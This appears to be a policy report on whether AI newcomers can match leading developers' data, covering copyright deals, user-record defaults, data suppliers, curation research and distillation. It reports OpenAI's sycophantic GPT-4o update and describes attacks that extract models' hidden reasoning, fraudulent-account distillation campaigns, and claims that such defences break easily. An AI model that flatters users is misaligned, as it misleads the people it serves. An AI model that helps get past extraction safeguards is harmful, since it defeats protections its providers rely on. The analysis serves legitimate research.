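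Nick Turley of OpenAI did describe a subtler kind of clause. He testified that Google had been able to pay much more for content and to obtain most-favoured-nation status, which means that the publisher may not offer a rival better terms than Google gets. Suppose a publisher charges Google €10 million for an archive and would let Tarn have it for €50,000, because Tarn is small and no threat. If the clause makes no allowance for the size of the buyer, that discount could oblige the publisher to cut Google's price too, so the publisher will turn Tarn away. The archive remains on sale to everyone, but at a price that only large companies can pay. Hitt replied that such clauses are common in the industry and have some benefits for competition, and again the District Court heard no contrary evidence. It would be worth knowing how many of these contracts let publishers give small buyers a discount.

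### Pirated books and scanned books

Starting in 2021, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. A group of writers sued the company.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A few months later Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The settlement left out duplicates and books without timely copyright registration, so the copyright owners of many of the seven million pirated copies got nothing.

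The next table shows the cost of the same number of books at three prices. The first price, $20, is my guess at the cost of a used book and the labour of scanning it.

| Way of getting a book | Price per book | Price of 500,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a used copy and scan it (illustrative) | $20 | $10 million |
| Anthropic's settlement for pirated copies | about $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| HarperCollins licence for three years | $5,000 | $2.5 billion |

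If the average book has 100,000 words, half a million books contain about 67 billion tokens, or half a percent of the unique text used to train Beam. Developers evidently value long, edited prose far more than its share of the tokens would suggest.

The settlement shows how an early mover can gain even when it ends up paying. Anthropic was a newcomer with little money in 2021, and the pirated books immediately gave it a large library. By the time it had to pay for them, it could afford to. It raised $13 billion in September 2025, the month it announced the terms. It had to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models and what it had learned from building them. A start-up that did the same today, and its investors, would know the price in advance.

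Alsup's ruling also left newcomers a lawful route that was cheaper than piracy or licensing, and many funded start-ups could afford its $10 million cost, though Tarn could not. That route may not last. Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, found for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful, because a flood of machine-written books could ruin the market for those written by people.

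In August 2026 the American campaign group Demand Progress called for a federal investigation into AI companies' destruction of the books they scan. Common Dreams' *'Hoard and Destroy'?* (2026) quotes a warning of a future in which "only the wealthiest incumbents can build high-quality AI models" and only they hold humanity's written works.

Cutting up books to scan them is unlikely to keep most titles from other developers, since destroying one copy of a novel that sold 200,000 leaves plenty to buy. The risk is greater for out-of-print books with a few dozen surviving copies, because a bulk buyer could take the last ones on the market. An inventory of what the companies bought would largely settle whether this has happened. Developers also have a legal reason to destroy the paper. Judge Alsup approved of the scanning partly because each digital copy replaced a printed one, so a company that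 kept both, or passed its scans to others, would have a weaker defense. As a result, developers can't easily pool their scans, and each has to buy and cut up its own library. A public collection of scans that any developer could use would help newcomers more than a ban on cutting up books.

### Rivals without a search engine

However, OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers without owning a search engine or a video site. Mehta found in 2025 that Google's models had no distinct advantage over others in factual accuracy or on technical benchmarks. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85 percent of the American chatbot market in December 2024 and that Google's Gemini had 7 percent. If unequal access to web pages were decisive, Gemini should have had the larger share.

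One reason for caution about these findings is that Mehta relied mainly on Google's executives and its paid expert, and the government's technical expert declined to say whose models were better. Google has also gained ground since. Both successful rivals built their early models while the web was open, so Reflection is the more relevant case for newcomers. It found enough text to train a strong model from scratch after many sites had restricted access. It has not caught up with the leaders, but a shortage of computing power could explain that as easily as a shortage of data.

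Rivals have had more trouble getting pages when a user asks a question. A model whose training ended months ago has no information about this morning's news, and it doesn't retain much of its training data. At the trial, a government expert described a model that answered only 38.2 percent of questions correctly without looking anything up, although the answers were easy to find in Wikipedia. Looking pages up fixes much of this, but it requires a good search index. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results, and Google declined, though it made such an arrangement with Meta. OpenAI was unhappy with the quality of its other suppliers and began building its own index.

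Publishers also restrict crawlers that fetch pages to answer users' questions. In the January 2026 analysis, 71 percent of the leading British and American news sites blocked at least one such crawler, and Googlebot was not among the crawlers counted. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the British order on publishers' choices, lists more equal competition between Google and its AI rivals among its expected benefits. A rival can train on an old copy of a newspaper, but to report last night's election result it needs either the publisher's permission or a search engine too important for the publisher to block.

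## User records, paid experts and curation methods

Reflection could train a strong model on text from the open web, but it couldn't crawl what people type into ChatGPT, the practice tasks Anthropic bought from specialists, or the rules Google uses to filter its pages. If rivals can't reproduce this private data and know-how, the leading developers could stay ahead even if everyone had the same books and websites.

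### What clicks, chats and work logs contain

When someone searches for "minimum stair width", skips two results, opens the third and doesn't come back, that is weak evidence that the third page answered the question. Thousands of these records help a search engine decide which pages to rank first. Google has far more of them than anyone else. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, Judge Mehta found that it received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. Bing would have needed more than 17 years to gather the user data that Google gathered in 13 months. Clicks help a chatbot find good pages, but they are much less useful for teaching it to write an answer.

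Chats contain more information, though it is harder to interpret. A developer can learn what people want from its model by reading their questions, and can spot errors from replies such as "no, I meant the German rule." But if a user asks one question and leaves, the developer can't tell whether the answer was good.

The most useful user records come from AI agents. A coding agent's log lists the files it opened, the commands it ran and whether the tests passed, and the AI developer may also see whether the programmer kept the result. One session can supply a task, an attempt and a grade, which are the main inputs to reinforcement learning.

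*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for consumers since the middle of 2026. Colville counts 29 Google products that Gemini's assistant can draw on, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and 18 Microsoft products for Copilot. A start-up's agent would have access to much less data about a person's day. Companies don't necessarily train on the data their agents can use. When Google introduced Gemini's ability to draw on its other products in January 2026, it said that it did not train directly on people's Gmail inboxes or photo libraries, but did train on some of their prompts and Gemini's responses.

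### What developers may do by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 privacy policies and related documents from six American developers and concludes that all six train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its policies don't mention the subject and the conclusion relies on a notice in its chatbot. The table shows the situation in May 2025, updated for a change Anthropic made that September.

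| Developer | Clear way to opt out | How long it keeps chats | Other user data it may train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not stated | Indefinitely | Uploaded files |
| Anthropic | Yes | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out | Feedback |
| Google | Yes | 18 months by default, three years if a person has reviewed the chat | Uploaded files, voice, data from other products |
| Meta | Not stated | Indefinitely | Posts, photos and captions |
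| Microsoft | Yes | For a limited time | Use of Bing and MSN, responses to advertisements |
| OpenAI | Yes | Indefinitely | Uploaded files |

Anthropic used to train on chats only if users asked it to. It still describes users as opting in, but the notice it showed existing users when it changed its policy in 2025 had the switch for training already on. This is presumably why King and colleagues count Anthropic among the companies that train on chats by default.

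The defaults have changed little since. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as training on conversations by default in September 2026, while Meta's rules vary by country and allow Europeans to object. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, a small site that restates what companies publish, found in December that 15 of 27 AI tools trained by default. It lists Microsoft Copilot among those that do not, which contradicts Begeek as well as King and colleagues. Microsoft sells several products under that name, so the sources may be describing different ones.

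These defaults leave users with little bargaining power. Opting out protects future conversations but, as Begeek points out, doesn't erase what a user has already shared. It also can't remove what a finished model has learned. DeepSeek and Mistral have the same defaults, so the defaults don't favour the leaders over their rivals. A newcomer can ask for the same rights over its users' chats, but it has far fewer users.

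A person's old conversations can also make it harder to switch assistants. Küsters and Kullas worry that people will stay with an assistant that stores their preferences because they can't take that history elsewhere, and suggest requiring dominant platforms to provide it in a form other software can read. ChatGPT already lets users download an archive of their chats. If a builder brought such an archive to Tarn, the small company that wants to answer questions about construction rules, Tarn would gain a customer and several years of real questions.

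### Whether more use makes a better model

Cursor, which makes a program for writing code, has published one of the clearest accounts of training on user records. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025), Cursor describes a scheme in which the model earns 0.75 points when a programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score of making a suggestion is

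$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The Tab model learns to make a suggestion only when there is at least a 25 percent chance that the programmer will accept it. After this training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

Cursor was handling more than 400 million of these requests a day, which few newcomers could match. But the method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor released a new version, collected data for about two hours and trained again. Last year's reactions would have been of little use, so a data lead fades quickly, and a company benefits much more from having users now than from having had them first. The argument about entrenchment depends on how the gain would change with, say, half as many users, which Cursor doesn't report.

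Singh, Nan and colleagues came closer to a controlled test in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained the same base model on different mixtures of data and tested it on questions similar to those on the site. The model won 23.5 percent of comparisons when the mixture contained no data from the site, and 49.9 percent when such data made up 70 percent of it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, did not improve. Training on the site's records made the model better at handling the kinds of request visitors made, but not more knowledgeable.

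That is a large benefit for a company whose customers judge its model by everyday requests. But Singh and colleagues trained one small model, so their experiment doesn't show whether a developer with 500 million users still gains anything from the next 100 million. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Chatbot Arena, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

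User records can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had more ratings than any rival, but those ratings partly measured how much people like agreement. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the model's tendency to flatter and agree.

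The best economic evidence on the loop comes from search. In an experiment for *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks. A third of those who accepted chose to keep using Bing afterwards, so many people had been staying with Google out of habit or a mistaken view of Bing. The economists also estimated from Microsoft's search logs that Bing's market share might barely change if it had Google's records of queries and clicks. If that is right, Google's user records, among the largest in the world, explain less of its dominance than habit does. Courts can order a company to share such records, but that wouldn't change people's habits.

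The history of chatbots also fits a weak feedback loop better than a strong one. OpenAI has had many more consumer users than Anthropic since 2022. If their chats were decisive, Anthropic should have fallen behind, but it is still one of the three leading developers. This is weak evidence, because the two companies also differ in staff, computing power and strategy.

A funded newcomer could probably match the leaders' user records for a single kind of work. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, collected a million conversations for its WildChat dataset by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for their consent. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on an open-weight model from Moonshot and trained it to work in Cursor's own product. Matching a general assistant's records across hundreds of subjects and languages would take far longer. Personal agents' records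 will probably be the hardest to match, if the agents' owners start to train on them, because a newcomer can't pay people to recreate ten years of email and calendars.

### Whether business customers train their replacement

Businesses get better terms than consumers. King and colleagues found that developers typically leave business customers' data out of training. OpenAI, for example, excludes it unless the organisation opts in. This weakens the data feedback loop, because many of the most informative sessions, in which experts use AI at work, are excluded.

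In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, William Dinneen and Vagle (2026) expect the largest AI companies to change or get around their promises as they gain market power. Suppose a developer trained on the work of insurance companies. Its model would get better at insurance, and open-weight alternatives would fall further behind. Insurers would come to depend on the model more, and would have to give it access to more of their work. Eventually the developer would know enough to sell insurance itself.

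The contracts are a serious obstacle to the first step. Anthropic's commercial terms state that it may not train models on what business customers put into its services. A developer that broke such a promise could face lawsuits and lose customers, but how much it would lose depends on competition, which is the strongest part of Dinneen and Vagle's argument. Take a developer that earns €10 billion a year from businesses and could gain €1 billion by training on their data. If 30 percent of its business would move to an equally good rival when the news came out, it would lose €3 billion, so keeping the promise pays. If customers had nowhere to go and only 5 percent left, it would lose €500 million, and only the courts or its conscience would hold it back. (These figures are invented and leave out damages.)

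It wouldn't need to break a contract, either, because it could offer a discount to customers who opt in or write new terms for the next renewal. Amazon is a worrying precedent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Amazon staff had used data about independent sellers to develop competing products, in violation of company policy. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that it would stop using sellers' non-public data to compete with them.

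An AI company that promises not to train on a customer's files can still compete with that customer. It can also see which tasks people pay for without training on their documents. Anthropic publishes analyses of the economic tasks people do with Claude, and it presumably has more detailed ones for internal use. In 2025 it released Claude Code, a coding agent that competes with Cursor, one of its customers. Demand for AI coding tools was already obvious by then, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic used Cursor's data.

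Dinneen and Vagle describe an incentive but don't document any developer secretly training on business data. The risk also varies by customer. A law firm whose value lies in how it drafts contracts has more to lose than a bakery that uses AI to write its menus. Worried firms can run an open-weight model on their own computers, which gives newcomers a selling point. A newcomer could also pay a few firms for access to their work and agree in writing not to compete with them. Such a deal would be easier for a newcomer to make than for a company already suspected of wanting to do everything.

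### Ratings, worked solutions and practice tasks

Developers can buy training data that their users don't provide. Data suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit people, test them, assign them work and check the results.

Ratings were the first big product. A worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. A common formula says that people should prefer answer A to answer B with probability

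$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, people should pick A 73 percent of the time, and if it scores A three points higher, they should pick A 95 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the workers' choices as closely as possible. The model can then grade millions of answers that nobody has read.

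*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for about 13,000 prompts and rank answers to about 33,000. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The following year, Meta used more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2, and the accuracy of its reward model was still rising when Meta stopped collecting comparisons.

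Worked solutions cost more because the worker has to be able to solve the problem. A structural engineer might calculate the load on a beam, explain each step and note the mistake a beginner would make. The model learns to imitate the whole solution.

Practice tasks are the newest product. A supplier builds an environment, such as a copy of an accounting program filled with invented invoices, then writes a task and a way to grade the result. Some graders are computer tests, and others are lists of criteria that experts write and a model applies. Writing these lists can take a lot of work. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a public test from 2025, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. Küsters and Kullas think training on such tasks will shift developers' attention from scraping the web to building precise tasks.

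These tasks wear out. In a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times and learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. With eight independent attempts and a chance p of success on each, the chance of getting a mixture is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

Some reinforcement learning methods compare a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, the chance of a mixed result is about 99 percent when the model succeeds half the time, but only 8 percent when it succeeds 99 times out of 100. As a model improves, its developer therefore has to keep buying harder tasks. A task that has become too easy for the leading models can still teach a newcomer's weaker model, and if contracts let suppliers resell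 it, they have good reason to offer it cheaply.

New tasks are expensive. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is more than half of the $2 billion Reflection raised in October 2025 to cover all its expenses, including computing power. Tarn could afford only a small set of tasks on building rules, though it might not need more.

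Pay for this work varies widely. In late 2025 Mercor said its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. A few years earlier, according to Time, a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text. Workers have sued Scale and Surge in California, arguing that the companies wrongly treated them as independent contractors.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

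In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers of training data. The stake carried no voting rights, but Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI group. The deal left Scale's other customers relying on a supplier nearly half-owned by a competitor.

Reuters reported that Google was Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year, and now intended to leave. Scale's revenue in 2024 had been about $870 million. Microsoft and xAI were also reported to be pulling back. OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale, though it had started to do so months before the deal. In July Scale cut 200 jobs, or 14 percent of its staff.

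Scale's customers were afraid of what Meta might learn about them, although Meta hadn't refused to supply anyone. A developer ordering training data has to explain what its model does badly and what a good answer looks like, and those instructions reveal its plans. The fear was reasonable. In late June, soon after the deal, Business Insider found that Scale had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link, some of them about confidential work for Google and xAI.

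Other suppliers took over the work quickly. Surge already had more revenue than Scale, and Turing, Labelbox and Handshake competed for the departing customers. Mercor's valuation rose from $2 billion in February 2025 to $10 billion in October. The large developers could switch because a data supplier owns little that others can't copy. Its main asset is a list of people, and a chemist who writes problems for Scale can sign up with Mercor the same day.

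The purchase therefore did little to shut rivals out of expert data. It didn't give Meta exclusive use of the best data either. Within a few months, Meta's researchers were also buying from Surge and Mercor, according to TechCrunch. More than a year later, Meta is not one of the three leading developers.

Shared suppliers can also help newcomers. A company that has spent three years writing tasks for OpenAI has learned what good ones look like, and it can use that experience for its next customer even if it can't reuse the tasks. Dependence on these suppliers could become a problem if the leading developers booked all the best specialists, or if several of them bought suppliers at once. But new suppliers can be set up faster than chip factories, which take years to build. Mercor, for example, was founded in 2023.

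A funded newcomer can buy the same kind of expert data as the leaders, but not as much of it. It could get quite close by paying well in a few chosen fields, and it should use more than one supplier. With its budget, Tarn would do better to hire three engineers directly than to pay a supplier's margin.

### Changing only the data

Finished models differ in size, design and training time as well as data, so comparisons between them don't clearly show how much skill in curation matters. Researchers have therefore kept the model and the amount of training the same and changed only the data. The table gives results from three such experiments on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores about 25 percent.

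| Experiment | Model and training held fixed | What changed in the data | Change in exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.8 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens | Kept only the web pages that a classifier rated as educational | 33% to 37% |
| DataComp-LM | 7 billion parameters, about 280 billion tokens | Replaced those educational pages with pages chosen by a different classifier | 37% to 51% |
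| Nemotron-CC | 8 billion parameters, one trillion tokens | Replaced the DataComp-LM pages with Nvidia's best selection | up 5.6 points |

The exam settings differed, so the gains can't be added together, but each team got a large improvement from much the same raw data, the free archives of Common Crawl.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at the company Hugging Face, describes the first experiment. Like Reflection, the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate a language model's judgments. Meta's Llama 3 rated about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. After training the classifier on these ratings, the researchers kept the pages it scored 3 or higher. They had instructed Llama to focus on school-level teaching, because otherwise it might have favoured technical papers.

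*DataComp-LM* (2024), by researchers from many universities and companies, describes a competition in which everyone starts with the same 240 trillion tokens and trains with the same program. The researchers' best filter was a simple classifier that kept the top tenth of pages. Its examples of good text were popular explanations from Reddit and a set of instructions and answers written largely by GPT-4. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the filtered text came close to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the exam, using less than a sixth of the computation.

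DataComp-LM also reports that the filters that agreed best with people's judgments of pages did not produce the best models. Its classifier's low score against the labels of Reflection's staff therefore doesn't show that the classifier would produce a worse model.

Strict filtering also makes a developer run out of fresh text sooner. Keeping only a tenth of the pages is fine for a short training run but not for a long one. Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia built *Nemotron-CC* (2024) partly to address this, by combining several classifiers and having models rewrite some of the text. Their full dataset contains about four times as many unique tokens of real text as the DataComp-LM selection, and a model trained on it for a trillion tokens did about as well on the exam as one trained on that selection. A newcomer therefore can't assume that the filter that worked best for small models will be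 the best one for a large model.

All three teams measured success largely with exam-style questions, and training on text that reads like a textbook tends to raise scores on those. A filter chosen by these scores might throw out jokes, quarrels and dialect that would make a model better at conversation.

### Open recipes in 2025 and 2026

Later projects published their full training recipes. Ai2 released *Olmo 3* in November 2025 with its training data, its code and copies of the model from many stages of training. The team started with about 9 trillion tokens and chose about 6 trillion for the main stage. To find a good mixture for the full-sized model, it trained many tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicted how the mixture would affect test results. The team then trained the full-sized model on another 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and reading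 exercises, followed by long documents.

Ai2 reports that its largest reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. The two models also differ in design and post-training, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it is good evidence that an outsider can reproduce most of what a strong commercial team does at that size. Ai2 says the computing power cost about $2.75 million. Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium has also released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

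A newcomer can also hire a specialist company to curate its data. Arcee, an American start-up, hired DatologyAI to curate the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters released in January 2026. Arcee says it spent about $20 million on that model and three smaller ones, including salaries.

The experiments needed to design a filter cost much less than the final training run. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models to design theirs, using about 80,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour. The leading developers can run thousands of such experiments, and can use models closer in size to their final ones, which makes the results more reliable. Their greater computing power therefore helps them produce better data.

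### How much the leaders keep secret

Published recipes help newcomers only as far as they resemble what the leading developers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition of an annual project, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The table shows results for two groups of questions, one on how a company got its data and the other on basic properties of the data, such as its size and mix of languages.

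| Company | Getting the data | Properties of the data | Overall score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 95 |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 41 |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 35 |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 14 |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 41 |

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Some companies did become more secretive, such as AI21 Labs, which stopped disclosing how much computing power it had used. But the averages don't show how much of the fall is real, because Wan and colleagues also made the questions harder. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Also, only seven companies prepared their own reports, half as many as the year before.

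Secrecy is also weak evidence that a company has a valuable method to hide. Mistral, which isn't a leading developer, scored zero on both groups of data questions. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to keep quiet about their data. A developer may be hiding where it got a book, which would matter much more in a lawsuit than to a competitor.

In a rare disclosure of what curation costs, IBM estimates that it spent $10 million on its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters, including $4 million on processing data and only $2 million on the final pretraining run. Leading developers surely spend much more, but if the proportions are at all similar, a newcomer that budgets only for chips will be badly short of money.

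Employees also take know-how with them when they leave a company. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, for example, founded Reflection. California, where most American developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher can't lawfully take a dataset to a new job, but she still knows which filters failed.

A funded newcomer can curate ordinary web text well enough, compared with the leaders, that curation is unlikely to hold it back. It can start from public recipes, hire experienced people and test its choices for less than the price of one large training run. The leaders' post-training data mixtures are harder to copy because they depend on tasks that outsiders have never seen and on experiments with models that only a few companies can afford to train.

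## Synthetic data and dependence on the leading developers' models

A newcomer that has never seen the leaders' practice tasks can ask a strong model to write new ones, along with solutions and grades. In theory, this lets small firms do without huge human datasets. Kapania and colleagues see a paradox, because the models that would replace the human data come almost entirely from the large companies that small firms want to challenge, and those companies decide who may use the models and for what.

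Their study examined how developers use synthetic data and didn't test this argument. Between May and August 2024, they interviewed 29 people from 14 organisations across the United States: 19 practitioners who build generative models or products, and 10 specialists in responsible AI. Practitioners liked getting expert-level mathematics and science examples without having to recruit mathematicians and scientists. They usually picked whichever teacher model was newest or easiest to get, and mostly checked its output by eye. One found that a model prompted for varied cultural stereotypes had produced only text about tacos, because of a single stray example in the prompt.

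Kapania and colleagues make the argument about dependence in their closing discussion, drawing on other scholars. But one practitioner they interviewed thought synthetic data helps companies set themselves apart, since they all start from the same web pages and no rival could reproduce a synthetic dataset even if told exactly how it was made. If so, skill in using a teacher model matters as well as owning one. The interviews also predate the first strong open-weight reasoning models. Whether the paradox still holds depends on how much a teacher model helps a newcomer and on who else can supply one.

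### What a student gains from its teacher

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trained one with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the other only to imitate about 800,000 examples it had prepared while building R1, its much larger reasoning model.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science questions | Coding |
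|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, practice only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B, imitation only | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

In mathematics, imitation closed 78 percent of the gap between the practice-only score and the teacher's score. In science it closed only 43 percent, perhaps because a small model can store fewer facts. Imitation also needed far less computing power than practice.

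Useful datasets can be much smaller than DeepSeek's. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

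Models trained to imitate a leading model can also improve less than they appear to. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests found little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. A newcomer therefore has to choose its prompts well. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a developer can use them to target particular skills.

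Distillation is common well beyond China. Nathan Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, calls it an industry standard. Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. The trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI also revealed that xAI had been distilling from OpenAI.

But a newcomer that relies on distillation has to wait for the leader to release each new model. Suppose it then needs twelve weeks to collect the model's answers, train on them and release the result. Even if its own model matches the leader's perfectly, it will always be twelve weeks behind, and further behind if the leader delays releasing its best models. Open-weight models lag by three to five months, which is about what we would expect if their developers depended on distillation, though slower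 access to chips could produce the same lag. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

### What the leaders forbid, hide and screen

The leading developers limit distillation through contracts, by hiding part of what their models write, and by checking who their customers are.

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. The fullest summary of the new restrictions is in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Anyone who aims to build a substitute for OpenAI's models may not use those models or their outputs to create training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data. This also applies to people who do such work for another company and don't train any models themselves. Anthropic also forbids training competing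 systems without its permission.

The ban on selecting data matters because Reflection, FineWeb and DataComp-LM all used a language model's judgments or writing to build their filters. Under OpenAI's policy, a newcomer with the same aim can't use GPT to judge which web pages to keep, even if people wrote all the text it then trains on. It is less clear whether the ban covers Tarn, the small company with a model for builders. Its model would be useless for most of what ChatGPT does, but a builder might well use it instead of ChatGPT, so a cautious lawyer would tell Tarn to ask OpenAI first.

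Developers can technically limit the use of a model's outputs as training data by hiding its reasoning. This reasoning, or chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps a model writes out before answering a hard question. The steps make good training material because they contain information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI shows users only a summary of them. To measure how much protection this gives, OpenAI trained copies of one model on either the full reasoning or the summaries of a much stronger model, using programming and defensive security tasks. It then gave both versions some reinforcement learning and tested their cybersecurity skills.

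| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, most time to think | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, most time to think | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, little time to think | 18.0% | 13.6% |

Students trained on the full reasoning did better when they could think at length, but worse when they had to be brief. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that Anthropic found a benefit in coding, where students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a test of fixing real software bugs, against 71.8 percent for students trained on summaries. These comparisons measure only the value of seeing the full reasoning. Measuring the value of distillation as a whole would also require the same student's score without any teacher. Training on summaries may already provide most of the benefit.

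Account screening is the third limit. Since November, companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models have needed its approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Apps that only use a model for their own features don't need approval. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it has tightened its checks on accounts for start-ups, education and security research, the kinds an honest newcomer would open.

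OpenAI and Anthropic both say their new defences work. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) gives OpenAI's results from automated attacks on its own models. Attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that distillers now get 90 to 99 percent less data than before.

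OpenAI's figures compare two different models as well as two sets of defences, and real attackers may try things that OpenAI's automated attackers didn't. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) doubt that many existing defences would hold against a determined copier. The defences also don't stop anyone from training on final answers, which customers must be able to read.

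Measures against distillation also burden ordinary customers. Apps that shorten or edit earlier parts of a conversation may now lose the model's reasoning, which makes the next answer slower and more expensive. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks less than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to a thousand per million, and it charges for blocked requests. OpenAI has not published a comparable rate. Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. At an illustrative €5 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in €5 million. A company that refuses that money takes the safety risk seriously, expects to lose more to the rivals it would be helping, or both.

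### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | AI agents, coding, data analysis, images |
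| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, but outsiders haven't seen all the evidence. It is also hard to tell from the totals how much the companies gained. DeepSeek's total, the smallest, is fourteen times the size of the dataset the Shanghai researchers used, but not every exchange becomes a training example, and developers use some only to compare models.

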